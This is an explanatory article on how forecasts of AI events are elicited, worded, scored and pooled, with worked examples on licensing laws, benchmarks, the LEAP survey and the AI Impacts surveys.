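# Estimating the probabilities of AI events: elicitation, time windows and correlated outcomes

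## Why are forecasts of AI events hard to test?

A forecast of an AI event is the probability that a particular event will happen in the development or regulation of artificial intelligence. For example, a legislature might pass a licensing law, an AI system might cause a costly accident, or a model might reach some score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Expert panels and public forecasting sites publish these forecasts so that governments, companies and funders can plan around them. How much weight these forecasts deserve depends on whether anyone can check them.

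A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance per year to a national licensing law for frontier models, under which developers would need a permit to train or release the most capable AI systems. A year without the law is consistent with that forecast, because the forecaster expected nine such years in ten, and so is a year with it, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. Testing a figure like 10% requires collecting many forecasts of 10%, waiting for the outcomes, and counting how many of the events happened.

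The licensing law can illustrate the basic vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Something that either happens or does not within a window, the period in which it must happen to count | A national licensing law passes between the start of 2027 and the end of 2029 |
| Resolution | The ruling on whether the event happened, under a written rule (the resolution criteria) | One US state passes a licensing law, Congress does not, and the judge rules "no" |
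| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and frequencies | Of fifty events that a forecaster put at 20%, about ten happen |
| Marginal probability | The probability of one event taken alone | The chance of a licensing law next year, whatever else happens |
| Joint probability | The probability of a particular combination of outcomes across several events | The chance that next year brings both a major AI incident and a licensing law |
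| Conditional probability | The probability of one event given that another has or has not happened | The chance of a licensing law next year if a major incident happens this year |
| Cumulative probability | The probability that the event has happened by a given date | The chance that a licensing law has passed by the end of 2029 |

Published forecasts are often cumulative, meaning they give the probability that an event happens by a certain date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of AI experts when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. An annual figure, like the 10% for the licensing law, is a hazard rate, the probability that the event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet.

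### Scoring a single forecast

Forecasters do not have to wait for a full batch before they start keeping score. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty, and the average penalty builds up as events resolve. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two most common rules are

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - \text{outcome})^2$$

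$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what actually happened})$$

Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that a licensing law will pass next year. If no law passes, the Brier score is (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.90, about 0.105. If a law does pass, the Brier score is (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 and the logarithmic score is −ln 0.10, about 2.303. A forecaster who said 50% would score 0.25 and about 0.693 either way.

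Scoring forecasts by the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. A forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance and says so expects a distance of 0.18, but she can cut that to 0.10 by saying 0%. Squaring the distance removes this incentive. Saying 10% then gives an expected penalty of 0.09, while 0% and 20% both give 0.10, so her best answer is what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule with this property proper, and both the Brier and the logarithmic score have it. Of two large forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

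The choice of scoring rule matters most near zero, where many AI forecasts sit. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) that the Brier score depends on the absolute error. If the true probability of an event is 10%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 20%. The logarithmic score gives that same forecast of zero an infinite penalty if the event happens. The two rules can therefore rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can persist even with unlimited data.

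### Few precedents

Proper scores favour the better forecaster on average, over many resolved forecasts. AI events do not supply many.

Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 2% chance of happening by a deadline, and another gives each a 5% chance. None of the ten happens. The probability of that result was 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, if the first forecaster was right, and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, if the second was. Their estimates differ by a factor of two and a half, which would matter a good deal to an insurer, but the result is only weak evidence for the lower one. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 58% chance.

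Each additional outcome in which the event doesn't happen adds little evidence. It would take 97 such outcomes in a row to favour the 2% forecaster by twenty to one, and a run that long has only about a 14% chance of occurring even if she is right. One event among the ten would also be weak evidence, favouring the 5% forecaster by a little less than two to one.

Seismologists have the same problem even with far more data. They divide a region into grid cells and forecast the chance of at least one earthquake in each. Serafini and colleagues compared two forecasts for 10,000 independent cells, one giving every cell a 0.1% chance and the other a third of that. They judged one forecast better only when a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. When the higher forecast was exactly right, the comparison was inconclusive 79% of the time with the Brier score and 70% of the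 time with the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast was right, it was inconclusive about 85% of the time with each score. Even with 10,000 cells, the higher forecast implies only ten with an earthquake and the lower one three or four, and those few cells provide most of the information.

A forecaster can build a good record on rare events, knowingly or not, by always predicting that nothing will happen. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of some large catastrophe. The average wait is fifty years, and until the catastrophe happens, people who say roughly 0% have a better record than people who say 2%. Even afterward, the Brier score barely favors the 2% forecaster. If the catastrophe comes in the fiftieth year, after 49 quiet ones, the 2% forecaster's penalties add up to 0.98 and the 0% forecaster's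 to 1.00. The logarithmic score separates the two clearly, but only once the catastrophe has happened.

All of this assumes that someone listed the right events. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is the main thing analysts cannot do for catastrophic harms from frontier AI, because many of the risks are unanticipated as well as unobserved. It describes a "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the rate of the listed events, and even weaker evidence about the rate of events nobody listed.

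One way around the shortage is to test forecasters on questions that resolve often, then trust them on questions that rarely do. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) doubt that this trust is justified. Someone may be well calibrated on whether an AI system will pass 90% on a named benchmark by next year but badly calibrated on when systems will reach human-level general intelligence. Good results on questions that resolve often are some evidence of skill, but too few of the other questions have resolved to show how much of that skill applies to them.

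### Distant dates

Many of the forecasts that matter most will not resolve for decades. In the same 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record in past forecasting tournaments) said 70%. If no such event happens, nobody can score either answer until 2051.

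Researchers can get evidence sooner by checking old forecasts whose dates have passed. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for forecasts of ten years or more in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, but learned little. Most of the old forecasters gave no probabilities, which makes their hit rates hard to interpret. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%. There was also usually no simple baseline for comparison, so an easy forecast looked as impressive as a hard one. Sometimes the data needed to judge a forecast were missing too. One team had to guess whether a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000 was correct, because its sources gave figures for other years.

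Short-range forecasts are easier to find. Most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known forecasting tournament, covered the next one to six months, and Muehlhauser concludes that they can reveal little about ten-year accuracy. Sempere adds that skill at short-range forecasting might even mislead over longer periods, because assuming that "things will change more slowly than you think" helps with questions about next month but perhaps hurts with questions about the 2040s.

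Researchers can at least include near and far dates in the same survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did so for software tasks, measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. The median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. Experts also forecast the longest tasks a model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, and their median was 3.4 hours. The 2026 forecast can be checked soon. A miss would be a reason to doubt the 2030 forecast, but a hit would add little support to forecasts that run to 2050.

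A long wait also leaves time for the forecast to change the outcome. If a high probability of disaster frightens people into preventing it, the forecast will look wrong. Sempere considers asking instead for the probability of disaster if nobody acts, but that question can never be resolved once somebody does.

### Definitions that shift

In 1964 a group of forecasters expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else would count. The wording doesn't settle this, so the forecast can't be scored. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements.

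AI forecasts are hard to test because they tend to use loosely defined terms. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues review, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. People confuse these two ideas in conversation, yet the median dates are 69 years apart. Benchmarks are more precise, but they become less informative as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% when the test appeared in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023. Leading models then clustered in the high 80s, and the test could no longer distinguish between them. A question based on such a benchmark may still have a clear answer long after the benchmark has stopped measuring what the question's author intended.

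Precise wording fixes part of this, but it can also exclude events that some readers would expect a question to cover. On 12 June 2026, two days after the Forecasting Research Institute closed its survey, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute ruled that this did not count as a major government restricting an AI release, because the models were already out and its question concerned the initial release. The ruling follows the written rule, but a reader who took the question to be about governments stepping in over dangerous models would have counted the suspension. A forecaster who had put 10% on such a restriction in 2026 would receive a logarithmic penalty of 2.303 if the question resolved "yes", but 0.105 if the year ended with a "no".

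### Outcomes that move together

The ten-event calculation assumed that the events were independent, but AI events rarely are. At a 2023 workshop that Metaculus ran with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, participants estimated the chance that the US would restrict the computing power allowed in training runs by 2025. They gave 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if it did not, so by their estimates a catastrophe would triple the chance of restrictions. (Only five or six people answered a typical question, so the exact figures deserve little weight.) Only one of the two estimates can be tested, depending on whether the catastrophe happens first.

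Events can also be linked without one causing the other, when a common driver changes the chances of several events at once. The pace of AI progress is one such driver. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, under different assumptions about that pace. Their median estimate for 2050 was 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The pace of progress plausibly affects laws, incidents and benchmark scores too. Events linked by causation or by a common driver form a correlated cluster.

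Clustering weakens an already weak test. In the extreme case, all ten unlikely events depend on one underlying fact, so either all of them happen or none does. If none happens, this provides only as much evidence as one event not happening. That result had a 98% chance if the lower forecast was right and a 95% chance if the higher one was, so the undecided onlooker's confidence in the lower forecast rises from 50% to just under 51%. Real clusters fall between this case and full independence, so their effective number of events (the number of independent events that would carry as much evidence) is between one and ten. Forecasters may be clustered too. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasting communities and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Agreement among ten forecasters may therefore be much weaker evidence than agreement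 among ten independent ones.

Suppose that three events each have a 10% chance per year from 2027 to 2029: an AI incident that costs more than $10 billion, a national licensing law for frontier models, and a binding international agreement on AI. These are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates. We can't tell from these individual probabilities whether an incident in 2027 would push a legislature to act in 2028, whether one country's law would make an agreement easier to reach, or whether faster AI progress would raise the chance of all three.

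## What must a question specify before its probability can be judged?

A 10% annual chance of a licensing law means little unless the question defines what counts as one. Congress might require developers to register their largest models but not to get permission before building them. Or it might require permission, but only starting in 2031. Two forecasters who both say 10% may be forecasting different events if they disagree about whether either of these laws counts.

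Good resolution criteria specify who must act, what they must do, how much of it is enough, when it must happen, which source decides, and how to resolve unclear cases. The table below lists these details for the licensing law in the three-event example (the incident, the law and the agreement) and for a question about software. METR, the source for the software question, is a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

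| | Governance | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Vague question | Will the US start licensing powerful AI? | Will AI soon handle long software projects? |
| Actor | Congress and the President | Any AI model, from any developer |
| Act | Enact a statute that makes developers get a permit before training or releasing a model | Complete software tasks 80% of the time |
| Threshold | The statute covers at least all models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations | Tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours |
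| Window | The bill becomes law between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 | METR publishes the result between the same dates |
| Deciding source | The official text of the statute | METR's published estimates |
| Unclear cases | State laws, executive orders and registration duties do not count | If METR changes its tasks, the newest version counts; if it stops publishing, three outside experts decide |

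The precise questions are narrower than the vague ones. A law that licensed data centres instead of models would not count in the first column, though many people would say the US had started licensing AI.

### Stages of a law

Someone proposes a law, a legislature passes it, and a head of state may have to sign it. The law then enters into force, its duties begin to apply, and eventually a regulator enforces them. Years can separate these stages, and a law can stall at any of them.

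The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU passed a second law, the Digital Omnibus, to postpone them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The answer is therefore "yes" to whether the EU would have a law on high-risk AI in force by September 2026, but "no" to whether companies would have to comply with the high-risk duties by then. A forecaster who took the original date as settled and gave the second question 95% would receive a logarithmic penalty of about 3.0, compared with 0.05 if the date had held.

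The criteria in the table use the day the bill becomes law, because official records make that day easy to establish. But a law signed in late 2029 would count even if no developer needed a permit until 2031. Enforcement is closer to what most people care about, but its start is harder to date because it could be the first inspection, the first fine, or the first fine to survive an appeal.

A question about an agreement must also specify what kind counts, since people use the word for anything from a treaty to a joint statement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's report, *"Robust Internal Control"* (September 2026), describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". A question about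 whether the US government and leading AI companies would sign a safety agreement in 2026 therefore resolves "yes", but adding "legally binding" changes the answer to "no". If the question says only "binding", a judge has to decide whether a moral obligation is enough.

The three-event example requires a binding international agreement. The accord is neither binding nor international, since no second government signed it. A safer wording would require at least two national governments to accept obligations under international law.

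### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the "all tasks" and "all occupations" dates comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, defines the first event as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the second as the point when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions cover feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

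If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date for occupations should then be no later than the date for tasks. The survey answers go the other way, and they have done so each time:

| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks by | 50% chance of all occupations by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
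| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the occupations question drew later dates than the tasks question. Respondents may not think of occupations as bundles of tasks. The questions also differed in other ways. The tasks version told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the occupations version did not. Before the final question, only the occupations version asked people to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Those earlier steps might well push the final answer later, but these surveys can't separate that effect from the effect of the wording. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In *FAQ*, a post on the survey's methodology, Grace calls the rounds very similar, so a gap in the 2024 answers could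 be explained in the same ways.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions. This makes sense if both are noisy measurements of one belief, but if respondents had two different events in mind, the combined date doesn't forecast either one.

A question using either definition would be hard to resolve, because neither names a source or a person to decide when machines have become better and cheaper. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a rule meant to be more practical, which counts work as automated even when the substitute is close rather than exact. For example, McDonald's uses screens and a counter in place of waiters, though a waiter might be more attentive. The rule settles in advance whether inexact substitutes count, but someone still has to measure how much work has been automated in this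 sense, and the paper expects this might take a small research project.

### Benchmarks that change

Benchmark questions look easier, because somebody publishes a number. The difficulty is that the test may change before the deadline.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts in its first report. For one early question, panelists forecast the best score that any AI model would reach on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the question in full. The question covers the three tiers of problems that existed in April 2025. If Epoch AI changes those problems, the Institute will pay for a test on the original set. If nobody has reported a score in the final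 year, perhaps because models have mastered the benchmark, at least three outside experts will help decide the result.

These clauses cover most of what could go wrong, but the one for models that turn out to have trained on the problems is vague. It allows the result to be "adjusted or disqualified" without specifying the size of the adjustment, so forecasters also have to guess what the Institute would do.

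Some benchmarks change by design. LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, adds new problems over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set for the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that scores on later sets may be lower. A question about reaching 33% must therefore specify which quarter's problems count.

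*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audited the public record behind such forecasts up to 12 August 2026 and compared METR's results for seven models under two versions of its test. Each doubling of the task length on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.0 to 2.6. Seven models is a small sample, but the result matters for the software question in the table. Counting METR's newest version means the question can still be resolved after a revision, but the revision could also bring the 40-hour mark closer without any improvement in the models.

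The audit also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) came from METR's current test. By a standard measure of concentration, the whole record is equivalent to 1.85 equally large sources. The 52 results cover only 26 models, because METR reports both the task length at which a model succeeds half the time and the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If METR's tasks happen to suit AI models unusually well, all 52 results will be too high.

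Costa describes his record as a sample, and he chose the models partly for an analysis that needed METR's figures, so the 73% may overstate METR's share of all the evidence. Even so, it is a good reason not to count METR's results as dozens of independent confirmations of a trend.

### The LEAP scenario question

LEAP also included a broader question about AI progress by the end of 2030, with three scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of freelance software jobs of roughly eight hours. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best human minds. In the report's first release, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

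Respondents to the questionnaire had to forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists" would choose each scenario as the best match when the Institute polls the panel in December 2030, rather than estimate that chance. A few lines later, they read a different instruction, to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views". More than a page of scenario descriptions followed the two instructions.

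The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks that the panel would collectively choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

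$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 0.36$$

Forecasting the panel's vote share is another separate question. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% otherwise. Her best forecast of the share differs from 23% and depends on the scoring rule. If the Institute scores her by squared error, as titotal says it does, her best answer is the average share weighted by her probabilities, again 36%. If it used absolute error, her best answer would be 20%.

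Experts with different beliefs can also give the same vote share. One might answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress has an even chance of happening and the panel will recognise it if it does. Another might answer 50% because he expects the panel to split evenly whatever happens.

The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". It also defended the question on the grounds that whether progress was "rapid" is a matter of opinion, so nobody could score the forecasts without a vote. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, added that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid no matter what, and that asking panelists to predict their peers' answers separates their own views from the panel's. He also said that the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, because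 each rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts that last point, but replies that a single number cannot separate a forecaster's view of AI from their view of the panel.

The corrected sentence is accurate, but readers still can't tell from it what respondents meant. At least one of them, a superforecaster, said afterwards that he had answered the wrong question. A model should therefore not use the 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

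Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, while the median Metaculus forecast put a reliable household robot in mid-2032. Someone who expects much less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to choose it, because there is no lower option.

### Unintended routes and judges

A question can also resolve "yes" in a way its author never intended. Congress might, for example, pass a narrow defence statute requiring permits for military models, with a definition broad enough to cover every large model but a waiver for all civilian ones. Read literally, the criteria in the table might count it. The probability of a "yes" is

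$$P(\text{yes}) = P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{event}) + P(\text{no event}) \times P(\text{yes} \mid \text{no event})$$

where the vertical bar means "given". Take the 10% chance of a licensing law in 2027, and suppose that a real law always counts. If there is also a 5% chance that something else satisfies the wording when no real law passes, the probability of a "yes" is 10% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.5%. Nearly a third of that comes from the unintended route. For an event with a true chance of 1%, the same loophole would account for more than four-fifths.

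Adding exclusions, the obvious remedy, makes the question longer. The LEAP scenario question ran to about three and a half pages, and titotal suspects that its length was part of why people lost track of what they had to answer. Exclusions can also remove cases that belong. For example, the limit to initial releases excluded the US suspension of access to two Anthropic models.

Judges can consider a question's purpose as well as its wording, but forecasters then have to predict how the judges will rule. If a panel rules correctly 90% of the time whether or not a licensing law has passed, a 10% chance of a law becomes an 18% chance of a "yes" ruling. Panels also cost money, and their membership changes. Under LEAP's scenario question, the Institute will recruit a new panel with the original mix of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists if that mix shifts significantly.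 Using judges only when a public source doesn't settle the question limits these problems to the cases that need a ruling.

For the scenario question, titotal would ask experts directly for the probability of each scenario, to learn what they believe, and then ask separately how the panel will vote, which can be scored. Asking both questions takes more time, and LEAP's experts already spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

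As a last resort, organisers can withdraw a question that proves ambiguous. Murphy and colleagues withdrew one about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways despite extensive vetting. Withdrawing a question keeps a meaningless score out of the record, but it also discards every forecast people made on it. If organisers wait until they know the outcome, their choice of which questions to drop can bias the record.

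## How does the way of asking and pooling change the answer?

Two surveys with identical resolution criteria can still get different probabilities if they ask about timing in different ways. In a fixed-year question, forecasters are given a date and estimate the probability that the event will have happened by then, while in a fixed-probability question they are given the probability and estimate the date. For example, a forecaster who thinks at the start of 2027 that a licensing law has a 10% chance of passing that year should answer "10%" if asked about the end of 2027, and "the end of 2027" if asked when the chance will reach 10%. In large surveys, answers to the two kinds of question don't match like this.

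### Naming the year or the probability

For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly gave half of the 2,778 AI researchers fixed-year questions and the other half fixed-probability questions. Each person saw the same form throughout. Chance alone decided who saw which form, so the two halves should have had nearly the same beliefs on average, and any large gap between their answers almost certainly comes from the form of the question. These are the median answers on when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

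| Fixed-probability question | Median answer | Fixed-year question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will the chance reach 10%? | In 5 years | What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% |
| When will it reach 50%? | In 20 years | What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% |
| When will it reach 90%? | In 50 years | What is the chance within 40 years? | 50% |

Researchers asked to name the date at which the probability would reach 50% put it 20 years away. Those asked for the probability at given dates said 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. When Grace and colleagues turned the answers into curves and pooled them, the 50% date was 17 years away for the half who named dates and 34 years away for the half who gave probabilities.

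The same gap appeared when the survey asked about automating all occupations. The median date for a 50% chance was 70 years away, while the median probability of full automation within 50 years was only 10%. An earlier round in 2016 showed the same pattern. So did a trial of the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to AI experts. However, AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* calls the evidence modest and reports no cases outside these surveys.

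Nobody knows which form gives more accurate answers, because most respondents think the events are still decades away. Grace and colleagues gave the two forms equal weight, so their published date of 2047 combines the answers of two groups that differed considerably. If they had used only one form, they would have published a noticeably earlier or later date, and readers would have had no sign that the wording mattered.

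Psychologists have compared the two forms on questions with known answers, with conflicting results. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values, so fixed probabilities were better for identifying skilled forecasters. But they also confused some people, who gave impossible answers such as a 75% value below their 50% value. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values, including in accuracy, and most participants preferred that form.

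These findings are compatible, because the answers to a question can rank forecasters consistently even if the answers are inaccurate. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy still shows who weighs more. Neither experiment used events decades away, so neither shows whether 17 or 34 years is the better estimate. For now, it is sensible to ask both kinds of question and publish both sets of answers. Interviewers can also ask an expert whose two answers conflict to reconcile them.

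### Percentages and odds

A much larger effect appeared when researchers changed how people wrote down the probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated threats to humanity. The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn one day becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. The median was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

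The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered. People may think of percentages as whole numbers between 1 and 99, which would push their answers up. The examples may also have pushed answers down, by leading people to put the probability of a rare disaster near that of death by lightning. Separating these explanations would require testing both formats with and without the examples.

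Grace doubts that the result undermines her own survey, in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. She argues that someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to write 5%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who had not. If 5% were a careless way of writing a tiny number, more thought should have brought it down. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once, and even if others reproduce it, the lower answers would not necessarily be better.

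The effect may well be smaller among trained forecasters, though we can't tell from the public survey how much smaller. Superforecasters routinely convert between percentages and odds, and many experts already had a figure in mind before being asked. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. Even a tenfold drop from a change of format, to 0.038%, could alter a decision about how much to spend on prevention.

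*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that odds can also mislead, because people who compare 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may take the larger number for the larger risk. It suggests giving the same figure in more than one format, and using counts rather than percentages for chances below 1%. This advice is for people who present risks to the public, but surveys could use it too. When a respondent enters 0.1%, the form could display "1 in 1,000, or 10 in 10,000" and ask whether that is what they meant.

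### The IDEA protocol

In most expert surveys, respondents answer each question once, alone, and never learn how anyone else understood it. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts answer twice, with a discussion in between. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it, and *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* applies it to natural resource management.

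Suppose five experts use IDEA to estimate the chance that a licensing law passes in 2027. They read the resolution criteria and the evidence, and each privately writes down a best estimate with a lower and an upper bound. Their best estimates are 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The organiser puts all five on one chart without names. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, a guide to planning trials of treatments for rare diseases, recommends this anonymity so that an expert's seniority or reputation doesn't affect how the others judge the estimate.

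The experts then discuss the chart. The one who said 40% had been counting executive orders, which the criteria exclude. The one who said 2% didn't know that a committee had scheduled a vote on a bill. The organiser makes sure everyone reads the question the same way but doesn't ask them to agree on a number. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in bioengineering, and avoided seeking consensus because peer pressure can distort individual judgements.

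Finally, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser pools them. The new estimates are 4%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 16%, which average 10%. The first-round average was 14.4%, and the whole drop comes from correcting one expert's misreading.

A one-shot survey would have kept the 40%, and its organisers could not have known that it came from a misreading rather than a real belief. The same problem arose with LEAP's scenario question. But one-shot surveys can reach thousands of people, and organisers can test the effects of wording by giving random groups different versions of a question, which a workshop of five people is too small to do.

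Discussion can also spread mistakes. If a confident expert wrongly tells the group that the bill has the votes to pass, all five may raise their second estimates. The estimates would then be closer together, which an onlooker could mistake for stronger evidence. The bioengineering team cites research in which sharing information made group forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA did well against prediction markets. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well the protocol works for laws and treaties on AI.

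### Reciprocal scoring

Discussion helps experts understand a question, but it doesn't reward them for being right. Scoring rules do, but only once the outcome is known, so a forecaster who won't be scored until 2100 has little reason to work hard today. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about human extinction, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly.

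Reciprocal scoring uses another group's forecast in place of an outcome that isn't yet known. The organiser recruits two groups of skilled forecasters and keeps them apart. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organiser scores her on how close she gets. Suppose the question is whether a binding international agreement on AI will exist by 2060, and the other group's median is 30%. Under squared error, a forecaster who predicted 28% gets a penalty of 0.0004, and one who predicted 50% gets 0.04. Both can learn their scores within weeks.

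The method relies on each group expecting the other to look for the truth. If a forecaster believes the other group is careful and well informed, and she can't talk to them, her best guide to their median is usually her own careful estimate. The same is true for the other group when they predict hers, so everyone has a reason to research carefully even though the scoring doesn't use the actual outcome.

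But if both groups make the same mistake, the method rewards it. Suppose every forecaster relies on the same history of arms-control treaties, and that history is a poor guide to AI. Both groups might settle on 30% and score very well, while a better-informed forecaster who said 5% would get one of the worst scores. A forecaster who knows something the other group doesn't, such as that negotiators have quietly given up, scores better by ignoring it. Both groups can also score well by simply copying a well-known published forecast.

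The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. This may be because more skilled forecasters see less danger. It may also be because people find it easier to predict a group whose views resemble their own, which puts anyone with an unusual opinion at a disadvantage, whether or not the opinion is right. To help distinguish these explanations, organisers could include questions that resolve within a year or two and check whether the people who predict other people's forecasts well also predict events well.

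### Turning three answers into a curve

A survey that asks for three dates or three probabilities doesn't show what chance each person gives to other time spans. For example, a researcher might give a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, but no figure for 30 years. Analysts estimate the missing figures by fitting a cumulative curve to each person's answers. They also need these curves to combine answers from the AI Impacts survey, since half the respondents gave dates and the other half gave probabilities.

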